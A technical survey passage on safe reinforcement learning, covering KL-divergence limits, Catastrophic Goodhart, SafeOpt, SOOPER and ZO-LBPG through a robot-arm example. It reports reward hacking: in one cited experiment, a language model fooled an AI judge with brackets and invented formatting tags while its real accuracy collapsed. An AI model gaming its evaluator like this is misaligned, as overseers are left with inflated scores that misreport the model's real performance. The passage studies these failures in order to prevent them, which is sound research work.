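| Chance of departure per step | Distance over 10 steps | Distance over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Over 500 steps, the distance from the clone is almost the same for a policy that departs from it at 1% of steps as for one that departs at every step. A radius of 0.3 would exclude both, because it allows departures at only about 0.02% of steps. This is cautious but leaves the agent little to learn. A designer who wants to allow the 1% policy has to raise the radius to 0.997, and the set then includes policies that cause a new accident in 99% of episodes.

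Macuglia and colleagues didn't run into this problem, because they used the Hellinger distance only in tasks with at most ten steps. But a robot that acts ten times a second reaches 500 steps in less than a minute.

KL divergence doesn't saturate as episodes get longer. If every step adds 0.01 nats, the total is 0.1 after 10 steps and 5 after 500, so it still distinguishes small departures from large ones. However, a designer who raises the limit for longer episodes also lets the agent depart further in a single bad decision.

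### When does a KL limit prevent over-optimisation?

Whether a strong optimiser can do harm within the limit depends partly on how large the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with *heavy tails*, where the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An agent can raise the share of answers with an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. These errors average 2,000, so the average reward rises by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Using errors above a million, the agent can gain as much with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The average reward can therefore grow without bound while the KL divergence goes to zero and the answers get no better.

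The same paper also defends KL limits. If the errors have light tails, as a normal distribution does, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy becomes arbitrarily good as the KL penalty weakens. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of these models overrated. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the reward by only 0.03. But they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so they don't believe the KL penalty alone explains why current training works.

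BRIDGE's scores have a known upper limit, so this failure can't occur there. But a bounded reward doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues' argument, because their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1.

Recent experiments show that the penalty often helps but isn't always the best choice. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared it with an alternative that steers training away from places where a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. Such sharp peaks are often errors in the reward. The table shows results for three sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5:

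| Task and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, learned reward model (3B), win rate | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths, language model as judge (1.5B), accuracy | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School maths, automatic check (0.5B), accuracy | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

In the second task, the unrestricted agent learned to fool the judge with brackets and invented formatting tags, and its real accuracy collapsed. The KL penalty prevented this. In the third task, where the reward was harder to exploit, the penalty only limited the agent's improvement. Gradient regularisation did best in all three tasks, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an error that forms a broad plateau instead of a sharp peak.

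Keeping an agent close to its base policy can also preserve the base policy's faults. In a simulation in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made hacking rarer than it was in the base policy. A stronger penalty pulled the agent back towards the base policy's mix of correct answers and hacks, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit for training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. If the agent sees only the checker's verdicts, no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers. The limit applies to KL penalties because they add no information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues have someone audit a sample of the accepted answers, and in their tests a correction based on these audits reduced errors and increased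 correctness.

Not all cutting-edge language models still use KL regularisation, although Cohen and colleagues wrote that all of them did. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with automatic checks, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

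### Would another divergence be better?

The main candidate is the *chi-squared divergence*, Σ (P(τ) − Q(τ))²/Q(τ), which grows much faster than KL when a policy amplifies something rare. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calculates how far a policy can raise the probability of an action that the base policy takes with a small probability q. Under a KL limit, the answer shrinks only like 1/log(1/q), but under a chi-squared limit it shrinks like √q. The table applies this to a behaviour in the kitchen and adds the Hellinger distance:

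| Base policy's share of episodes | KL at most 1 | Chi-squared at most 1 | Hellinger at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 11% | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 17% |

The three limits are on different scales, so only the change from row to row is informative. Chi-squared gives by far the best protection against behaviour to which an imitator assigns a very low but nonzero probability, the kind that concerns Cohen and colleagues. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduces a preference-learning method based on this divergence.

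*Correlated Proxies* applies it to how often each policy visits each state, rather than to whole trajectories. If the flawed reward correlates with the true one in the states the base policy visits, the flawed reward minus a suitable penalty gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. In the tests mentioned earlier, this penalty beat the industry standard, a KL penalty on actions. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), has the agent maximise its true reward in the worst case the correlation allows.

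Comparing state visits would also avoid saturation, since a policy that departs from the clone at 1% of steps, and returns immediately, differs in about 1% of its visits however long the episode is. But an accident that happens once in every 500-step episode takes up only 0.2% of the visits. A limit on chi-squared divergence would still rule it out if the base policy never had such an accident and the agent knew the visit frequencies exactly. However, *Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' states apart, and such a network could easily miss an accident it has rarely or never seen.

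## Can an agent stay safe throughout learning when costs can be measured?

If the kitchen arm has a force sensor, it can limit harm directly instead of using distance from a demonstrator as a substitute. It starts with behaviour known to be safe and adds new behaviour once its measurements suggest the limit will still hold. In tests, including some on a real remote-controlled car, agents have learned this way while keeping their average cost within the limit. The guarantees are harder to rely on, because they usually require a safe starting policy and one of the main proofs overlooks part of the risk.

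### Starting from one safe setting

SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that needs a limit on the RKHS norm, is a simple example of this approach. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for choices that don't involve states, such as picking a speed for the arm. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

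ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

where ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible score at x, L is the limit on how steeply the score can change, and h is the safety threshold. With the earlier threshold of 5 and slope limit of 10, the arm could start with speeds up to 0.8. If it tries 0.8 and finds that the score there is at least 7, it can add speeds up to 1.0.

SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one it is most uncertain about. Sui and colleagues compared this with a rule that only looked for high scores inside the safe set. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored mediocre settings at the boundary that would have led to better ones. They also used recordings of how rats with spinal cord injuries responded to electrical stimulation, where bad settings are often painful. An unrestricted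 algorithm soon chose a setting below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the available range.

SafeOpt can only reach settings connected to its starting point by safe steps. If speeds between 1.0 and 1.2 shake water out of the cup, the arm will never try 1.3, even if that speed works well. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes an algorithm without this limitation, but that algorithm needs a larger set of safe starting points. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to flight controllers and dropped the slope limit, using only the statistical model to determine what was safe.

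### Switching before the budget runs out

SafeOpt chooses a setting and waits for the result. A robot arm makes many decisions in one episode, so it can stop a risky attempt halfway through. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, does this by checking each action before taking it.

The method starts with a *fallback policy*, which is cautious and assumed safe but may be poor at the task. It can come from a simulator, recorded data or safe demonstrations. The agent also trains an exploring policy, which proposes an action at every step. Before taking the action, the agent calculates

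Φ = cost so far + gᵗ · Q(s, a)

where t is the number of steps already taken and g is the discount factor. Q is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action a in state s and follows the fallback policy from then on. If Φ is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy.

Ideally, Q would be the highest cost under any dynamics model that fits the data, but finding the worst model is intractable. SOOPER instead predicts costs with its best-estimate model and adds a penalty of λσ at each step, where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state.

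Suppose the arm's cost measures how hard it bumps into things, the budget is 2 and g is 0.9. One episode could go as follows:

| Step | Discounted cost so far | Cautious estimate Q | Φ | What the arm does | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Explores | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | Explores | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.67 | Explores | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.9 | 2.16 | Switches to the fallback policy | – |

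At step 4, the proposed action would push the estimated total cost over the budget. The arm can still switch safely to the fallback policy because the check at step 3 already included the cost of following that policy from step 4 onwards. If step 3 went as the model predicted, the estimated total after switching remains 1.67.

The allowed region grows as the arm learns. Suppose 1.0 of the 1.9 in step 4 is a penalty for uncertainty. After more episodes, the model becomes more accurate and the penalty falls to 0.5, which reduces the 1.9 to 1.4. In the same situation, Φ is then 0.77 + 0.729 × 1.4, or about 1.79, so the arm can take the action it previously had to avoid.

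Vignola and colleagues later replaced the penalty with a finite sample of dynamics models and required the agent to stay within the limit under all of them. Their agent also limits how uncertain its plans may be, so it doesn't need a separate bonus for exploring.

### Does the switch guarantee safety?

Theorem 1 of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. This is per-policy safety, so a single episode may still exceed the budget. The theorem assumes that

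- the randomness in the dynamics is independent Gaussian noise,
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known limits (their Lipschitz constants),
- the agent knows an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which is as hard to verify here as in SafeOpt,
- the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay within the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ, and
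- the fallback policy meets the budget under every model in the initial set, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The theorem also requires a very high λ. With four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, costs of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a confidence multiplier of 2, the formula gives λ = 540, so a total uncertainty of 0.004 would use up the whole budget of 2.

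Even under these assumptions, the proof has a gap. Suppose every fast movement has a 50% chance of causing a bump that costs 3.8 in the next step, and the fallback policy never causes one. Suppose also that these values are known exactly, so there is no penalty for uncertainty. The expected discounted cost of one fast movement is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is below the budget of 2, so the arm makes it. If there is no bump, the cost so far is still zero, so the arm moves fast again. It repeats this until it causes a bump, which brings the expected discounted cost of the episode to about 3.1, over the budget.

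The proof averages over all outcomes of the last exploratory step, but the agent switches mainly after bad ones. After a good outcome, it can take a new risk with nearly the full budget.

The error is small if costs build up gradually. When chance can raise the estimated total by at most 0.1 in one step, the expected cost can't exceed the budget by more than 0.1. The error is largest for rare and serious accidents, which matter most for safety. A stricter rule could subtract the expected cost of each risk from the budget even when nothing goes wrong. In the example, the arm would have 0.29 left after its first fast movement, which isn't enough for a second.

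The proof also requires the agent to follow the fallback policy for the rest of the episode once it has switched. The published pseudocode repeats the test at every step and omits this requirement, so anyone implementing SOOPER should add it.

### How the agent learns to avoid the switch

The exploring policy trains on simulated episodes from the learned dynamics model, where a bump does no damage. An episode ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the fallback policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from there.

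Suppose a reckless plan would earn 10 without interruption, but the switch comes after it has earned 2, and the fallback policy would earn 3 more. The reckless plan is then worth only 5 in the simulation, so the agent instead learns a careful plan that earns 7 and never triggers the switch. Training therefore needs no separate treatment of the cost limit and can use standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

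When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in simulations of a pole on a cart and a race car, the agent continued to incur high costs, because training gave no signal that its plans would trigger the switch to the fallback policy in the real environment. With early endings, the agent used the fallback policy less and less.

The agent also receives a bonus for plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Without this bonus, it might settle for the best policy in the current safe region and never collect the data that would enlarge it. Uncertainty makes an action more attractive during planning but less likely to pass the safety test.

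This combination makes it possible to bound the regret over all N episodes:

total regret ≤ O(Γ^(7/2) · √N)

Γ is the *maximal information gain*, a measure of how much roughly N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. It is small for very smooth functions, which an agent can learn from a few examples. The average regret is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

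Earlier methods typically guaranteed only a good final policy. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), for example, the agent first explores without regard to reward, so it may perform very badly until that phase ends. SOOPER's regret counts every episode, including those that end with the fallback policy.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from the RWRL and SafetyGym benchmarks and a race-car simulator. They trained the fallback policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length, and then continued training under the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with three baselines that started from the same policies. Like SOOPER, SAILR hands control to a backup policy when an action looks unsafe. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for constrained MDPs that don't guarantee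 safety during learning.

SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within the limit. The researchers show most rewards and costs only as graphs, without giving exact figures. The other tests used different sources for the fallback policy:

| Test | Fallback policy learned from | Result |
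|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, using camera images | A simulator with wrong physics | Within the limit, nearly optimal |
| Steering past hazards to a goal | 2 million recorded transitions | Within the limit, better than all baselines |
| Real race car avoiding tyres | A simple simulator | Within the limit, about twice the fallback's reward |
| Real race car avoiding tyres | About ten minutes of real driving | Within the limit, nearly optimal |

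The race-car tests are the most convincing, since the car makes 60 decisions per second and has delays in its controls and measurements. The cost depends on a collision's energy, so a hard crash counts more than a light touch. But the researchers report averages over five runs, which can stay within the limit even if the car sometimes crashes.

The simulated results are also averages over 128 episodes at a time. They show that the gap in the proof didn't cause large excesses in these tasks, but they don't show what would happen with rarer and more serious accidents. The implementation differs from the theory by using a group of neural networks and treating their disagreement as the uncertainty.

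In further tests, SOOPER stayed within the limit when the researchers added random noise of up to a quarter of the maximum control signal. It also reached good policies from three fallback policies that differed in how cautious they were. All three met the limit, so this test doesn't show what happens when the fallback policy is unsafe.

The fallback policy also helps the agent learn. In one task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. An agent that trained its exploring policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. Another agent started from a policy for the larger goal, but when an action looked risky, it could only brake. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the policy for the larger goal both as a starting point and as its fallback.

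When no fallback policy is available, *RECREG* (2026) trains one alongside the task policy and lets the task policy act only in states from which the fallback is estimated to be safe. As the fallback improves, it can rescue the agent from more states, so the safe region grows. However, the safety guarantee assumes that the fallback is already safe in every starting state, and early estimates can wrongly allow unsafe actions.

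### Exploring before the goals are known

A method from October 2026 controls risk before the episode starts. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with finitely many states and actions and several rewards, such as one for speed and one for smoothness. Their agent knows a safe policy whose expected cost, c, is strictly below the limit d. It also has a candidate policy that it would like to try, and it calculates an upper limit U on that policy's cost from the data so far. If U is above d, it runs the safe policy with probability

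(U − d)/(U − c)

and the candidate otherwise. Suppose the limit is one contact per episode, the safe policy averages 0.2, and the candidate could average up to 3. The agent then runs the safe policy with probability 2/2.8, or 71%. The expected number of contacts is at most 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 3, which is 1. As the agent collects data, U usually falls and it can try new policies more often.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this gives zero constraint violation throughout learning. Their proof avoids the gap in SOOPER's because the agent fixes the probabilities before the episode, so the expected cost is a weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. But "zero violation" applies to the mixture of the two policies. The agent picks one at the start and follows it to the end, so in 29% of episodes the arm may run a policy that averages three contacts, and nothing stops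 it after the first two.

This definition allows the agent to sometimes act at random in the first episode, because the candidate acts at random before there is any data. In an episode of ten steps with at most one contact per step, the formula gives a 92% chance of running the safe policy and an 8% chance of moving the arm at random. This keeps the expected number of contacts within the limit, but the owner might not call it safe.

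The first version of the method, CSTRL, requires the weight of each reward in advance. The second, PF-CSTRL, explores safely without the weights, choosing policies that lead to situations it has little data on. Afterwards, it can calculate a safe policy for any weights without further trials. The shortfall from the best safe policy is at most on the order of 1/√T + 1/√K, where T is the number of exploratory episodes and K the number of planning steps.

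PF-CSTRL would suit a household whose members disagree about how the arm should move, because the arm could collect its data once and calculate a new policy whenever their preferences changed.

The bound on the shortfall depends heavily on how cautious the safe policy is. Its main term contains the square of H/(d − c). With H = 10 steps, a limit of d = 1 and a safe policy that averages c = 0.2 contacts, this factor is about 156. If the safe policy averages 0.9 contacts, the factor rises to 10,000 because the agent has little room to try anything else.

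If the agent doesn't know the safe policy's cost, it can run that policy repeatedly to measure it. In the example with 0.2 contacts, this takes at most about 20,000 episodes, with 100,000 episodes planned in total and δ = 0.05. If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, it has to search for one and may exceed the limit while searching. The total violation then has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of later episodes. Li and colleagues prove these results but don't report experiments.

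### A growing region or a fixed set?

BRIDGE can never try a brisk movement outside its radius, whereas SOOPER can move towards one in small steps, as long as each step appears safe given the measured costs and the assumed smoothness.

Both methods have a bonus that favours unfamiliar actions, but SOOPER's safety test also counts the uncertainty about those actions as a cost. The arm would therefore probably have to learn from slightly faster movements before moving fast with a tilted cup.

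However, SOOPER protects only against costs that the agent can measure. If the force sensor is in the gripper and the arm hits the owner's elbow with its middle joint, the recorded cost is zero, so SOOPER doesn't limit how often the agent can repeat the movement. BRIDGE's limit on how often new harms can occur doesn't depend on measuring them.

An agent could use both protections by exploring only with policies from BRIDGE's set and using the clone as its fallback policy. Somebody would first have to check that the clone meets the cost limit.

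### What would it take to use preferences?

SOOPER's safety test uses costs but not rewards. If a sensor measures the cost, the owner's choices between movements could replace the reward without affecting the test. A wrong estimate of the owner's preferences would make the arm less useful, but it wouldn't change the conditions under which the arm switches to its fallback policy.

Learning would be more complicated because SOOPER plans with a reward for every step, while the owner compares whole trajectories. The agent would have to divide the learned score among the steps, which is easy if the features are sums over steps. It would also need a cautious estimate of the fallback policy's score to use when a simulated episode ends early.

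The switch could also cut short the episodes whose comparison would teach the agent most, because the arm may reach its budget before it completes a jerky movement. The owner would then compare two episodes that differ less because both end with the fallback policy. The regret bound would need a new proof that accounts for this.

Replacing the measured cost with a person's judgement is much harder. Wendl and colleagues extend their theory to unknown cost functions, but the agent still observes a numerical cost at each step. A person who watches a recording afterwards can't supply that number in time for the next decision. The agent would need a model that predicts the person's judgement of each step, with a reliable limit on the prediction error.

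Comparisons also don't show where the limit is. The owner may consider one movement less harmful than another even when both are unacceptable. Somebody has to judge whether a movement is acceptable in itself, or compare it with one known to be exactly at the limit. Chen and colleagues use such judgements of harm to estimate how far each policy is inside its limits, and they keep a minimum margin throughout learning.

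## Can an agent stay safe throughout learning when people must judge safety too?

People can replace a sensor that measures safety, but only if they answer an enormous number of questions. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues presented ZO-LBPG (Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient). Under certain assumptions, it provably keeps every policy during learning within limits that only people can judge. It stayed within the limits in two simulated tests, where a program stood in for the people and answered about 40 million to 1.3 billion questions per run. Earlier methods often end with a safe policy but can breach the limits during learning.

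### A penalty that reacts too late

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

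The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels fix the zero point of the cost, so answers above zero count as harmful. Ideally, every answer would be below zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this an "expected safety constraint". Training then maximises

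average reward − λ × average cost

where the penalty weight λ rises while the recent average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on test prompts had dropped from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values of λ too, and all of them gave a worse balance.

These methods are called *primal-dual* because they adjust the policy and the penalty weight in turn. Their weakness is that λ changes only after the cost has changed. Suppose the kitchen arm may make one contact per episode. A careful policy scores 1 and makes no contacts, while a quick one scores 3 and makes two. With λ at 0.8, the quick policy is worth 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so the arm uses it and breaches the limit. If λ then rises by 0.3 to 1.1, the quick policy is worth 0.8, so the arm switches to the careful one.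 Contacts are now below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.8 and the arm returns to the quick policy. It keeps alternating between zero and two contacts, like arm A in the earlier comparison.

Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, which can reduce these swings but doesn't rule out breaches. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee even for the finished model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) gives guarantees for a primal-dual method that learns directly from human judgements, but they cover only the average over training. Chen and colleagues use this method as their baseline.

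### Three yes-or-no questions

ZO-LBPG assumes that every trajectory has a hidden helpfulness score and a hidden harmlessness score for each limit. A policy's constraint margin is its average harmlessness minus a threshold b, so a positive margin means the policy is within the limit. The agent never sees the scores. It learns about them from three kinds of question:

- Is this trajectory more helpful than that one?
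- Is this trajectory more harmless than that one?
- Is this trajectory harmless enough?

The agent uses the last question to locate the limit. The judge answers "yes" with probability σ(harmlessness − b), as if comparing the trajectory with an imaginary one exactly at the limit, b. Safe RLHF's cost model uses the same method.

The agent then inverts the formula to estimate a score from the judges' answers. If 60% of judges say a movement is harmless enough, its estimated score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the threshold. A unanimous "yes" would give an infinite score, so Chen and colleagues replace the ends of the curve with straight lines. The agent averages the estimates over many trajectories to get the policy's margin.

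The agent infers how harmful a movement is from how much the judges disagree about it, so it needs many independent answers about the same trajectory. The arm's owner would probably give the same answer 64 times in a row, and the agent could not infer the size of the harm from that.

The agent must also know the *link function*, the formula that turns scores into answer probabilities. Suppose 90% of the arm's movements are 0.5 above the threshold and 10% are 5 below it. The true margin is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.05, so the policy is unsafe. Suppose also that judges answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The share of "yes" answers for the worst movements rises from 0.7% to 5.6%, so those movements appear to be only 2.8 below the threshold. The good movements appear to be 0.45 above it. An agent that ignores random answers calculates a margin of about +0.12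 and considers the policy safe. Adding more judges would make the agent more confident without correcting the error.

### Finding a better policy without a reward model

To find which changes would help, the agent alters the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has people compare the altered policy with the original. It multiplies each direction by the estimated difference in score, then averages over many pairs and rescales the average to estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Such methods are called *zeroth-order* because they use only scores, not derivatives.

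In earlier methods, all the pairs in a round shared one random direction. The resulting estimates are right on average over many rounds, but any single estimate can be far off, which makes it too unreliable for checking whether the next step is safe. ZO-LBPG draws a new direction for each pair.

It also reduces chance differences by running both policies in a pair with the same random numbers. Suppose the original policy moves fast with probability 0.50 and the altered one with probability 0.52. At each step, the agent draws a number between 0 and 1, and each policy moves fast if the number is below its own probability. The policies act differently only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.52. Over ten steps, this happens at least once in 18% of pairs. With separate random numbers, the two would act differently at least once in 99.9% of pairs, mostly by chance.

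A language model can easily reuse a random seed. A real robot arm can also reuse the random numbers behind its own choices, but it can't make the water in the cup slosh exactly the same way twice.

### One step with a log barrier

Instead of a penalty that changes after a breach, ZO-LBPG maximises an objective that falls without limit as any margin approaches zero:

helpfulness + η × Σ ln(margin)

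The sum runs over all the limits, and the small constant η sets the strength of this *log barrier*. For a single limit, the gradient of the objective is

g = helpfulness gradient + η × (harmlessness gradient)/α

The true formula divides by the margin, but the agent only has an estimate of the margin. ZO-LBPG instead divides by α, the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval, so the barrier pushes harder when the agent is less certain.

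Suppose the arm's policy has one parameter, and a higher value makes its movements bolder. Per unit of the parameter, helpfulness rises by 0.4 and harmlessness falls by 0.8. Let η be 0.05, and let the margin and gradient estimates each be uncertain by 0.1. If the estimated margin is 0.30, then α is 0.20 and

g = 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.8/0.20 = 0.2

so the arm should become bolder. The agent multiplies g by a step size ψ, the smaller of two values:

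1/(M + 10Mη/α + 8ηβ²/α²) and α/((√(Mα) + 2β) × |g|)

M is a known limit on how sharply the gradients can change, here 0.5. β is the highest plausible rate at which the margin changes, here 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The first value is 1/9.85, or 0.10, and keeps the step short enough to improve the barrier objective. The second is 0.47 and ensures that one step can't use up more than half of the margin. The agent takes the smaller value and raises the parameter by 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. Even in the worst case, this lowers the margin by less than 0.02, leaving it above 0.18.

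The table shows how the step depends on the margin:

| Estimated margin | Lower bound α | g | Step size ψ | Change in boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.10 | +0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | – | Stops |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.007 | −0.003 |

With perfect information, the arm would stop at a margin of 0.10. Because of the uncertainty, it stops at an estimated 0.20 and gives up some helpfulness. More judgements would let it move closer to the limit.

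The agent also keeps each alteration so small that the altered policies, which the arm runs too, can't use up the remaining margin.

### What the guarantee costs

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within every limit, including the altered ones. The main assumptions are:

- The agent starts from a policy that it knows to be safe, with some margin.
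- It knows how sharply the scores can change with the parameters.
- It knows the link function.
- It can replay the same random numbers for both policies in a pair.
- Near the limits, some small change always improves every margin that is close to zero.

The last assumption ensures that the barrier eventually becomes strong enough to keep every margin above a fixed floor. Otherwise, the margin could keep halving. The floor shrinks exponentially with the number of limits. In the most favourable case, it is 0.08η for one limit and about 0.00001η for three.

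A further theorem establishes that the final policy is nearly as helpful as the best safe one, but it requires a condition that ordinary softmax policies violate as they become almost deterministic. Chen and colleagues use softmax policies in their first test. The proof of safety doesn't require this condition.

To come within roughly ε of the best safe policy, the agent needs on the order of

ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human answers

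where d is the number of policy parameters. For ε = 0.1, the leading terms are one million trajectories and 100 million answers, before any constants. At ten seconds per answer, that is a year of full-time work for about 140 people. An agent that could measure rewards and costs directly would also need about ε⁻⁶ trajectories. The difference is that people have to judge each trajectory about ε⁻² times, or 100 times here.

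The leading terms don't depend on d, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but at ε = 0.1 the other terms are larger for any policy with at least three parameters. With eight parameters, those other terms come to about 51 million trajectories and 330 billion answers. Language models usually have billions of parameters, so the method would be practical only if adjusting a handful of them were enough.

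### Two tests with simulated judges

The first test was a small artificial task with six states, three actions and three limits. Its designers made helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so the most helpful policy breaches all three limits. Both methods started from the same safe policy and made 2,000 updates in each of ten runs. Each question got 64 simulated answers in the low-noise setting and eight in the high-noise setting, which also used fewer trajectories.

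| Method | Noise | Updates that left a limit breached | Lowest margin of any policy run | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The starting policy's shortfall was about 1.44, so under low noise ZO-LBPG achieved about 60% of the possible improvement and the primal-dual method about 94%. The primal-dual method's average margin was close to zero in the second half of training, as its theory predicts. With other settings of that method, 33% to 83% of updates also produced a policy that breached a limit.

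Without shared random numbers, ZO-LBPG's shortfall rose only from 0.58 to 0.65, and the method still never breached a limit. Doubling the number of compared pairs reduced the shortfall to 0.48.

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with eight adjustable parameters and one limit. Each of the three runs made 300 updates and used 256 simulated answers per question, for a total of about 157 million answers per run.

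| Method | Updates with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No limit (one run) | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39. The primal-dual method's lead came partly from policies that breached the limit. If we count only policies within the limit, its average falls to 2.86, still above ZO-LBPG's 2.74.

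The evidence for safety is weaker here than in the first test. The margins have a standard error of about 0.05, so there could have been a slight breach even though the lowest estimate was +0.025. Chen and colleagues also write that none of the altered policies were unsafe, but they measured only the average margin of those policies in each round. Each policy produced a single response, which is far too little to check it individually.

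In both tests, a program simulated the human judgments. In the first, it drew the answers from the hidden scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the second, it did the same with scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, which derive from human labels. The answers therefore matched the assumed link function exactly and were independent of one another, but real judges' answers might meet neither condition.

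The settings also departed from the theory. The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − Tδ after T updates. With 2,000 updates and a δ of 0.05, this bound is −99, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would need a δ of 0.000025. For M, the theory's formula gives about 110 in the first test, but the researchers used 0.5. They got this value by measuring how sharply the scores changed during the runs and multiplying by five, but someone training a real arm would need a limit like this before the first run.

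### What an average can hide

ZO-LBPG's limits apply to a policy's average harmlessness, so single outputs can still be harmful. In the language-model test, harmlessness ranges from 0 to 5, and the average must be at least 2.25. The final policies averaged about 2.42, a margin of about 0.17. The cost model classifies a response below about 1.7 as harmful, but a policy could average 2.42 by scoring 4 on 60% of its responses and 0.05 on the other 40%. The final policies were probably not this uneven, but the limit would have allowed it.

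A designer could raise the threshold, or have judges score only whether each trajectory contains an accident, so that the average becomes an accident rate. But measuring the rate of very rare accidents would take a great many trajectories. ZO-LBPG also can't interrupt an episode that is going badly, whereas SOOPER can switch to its fallback policy at any step.

### Learning only from recordings

An agent can avoid dangerous exploration altogether by learning only from recorded behaviour, as the three methods below do. BRIDGE instead uses recordings to build an offline confidence set and then explores inside it.

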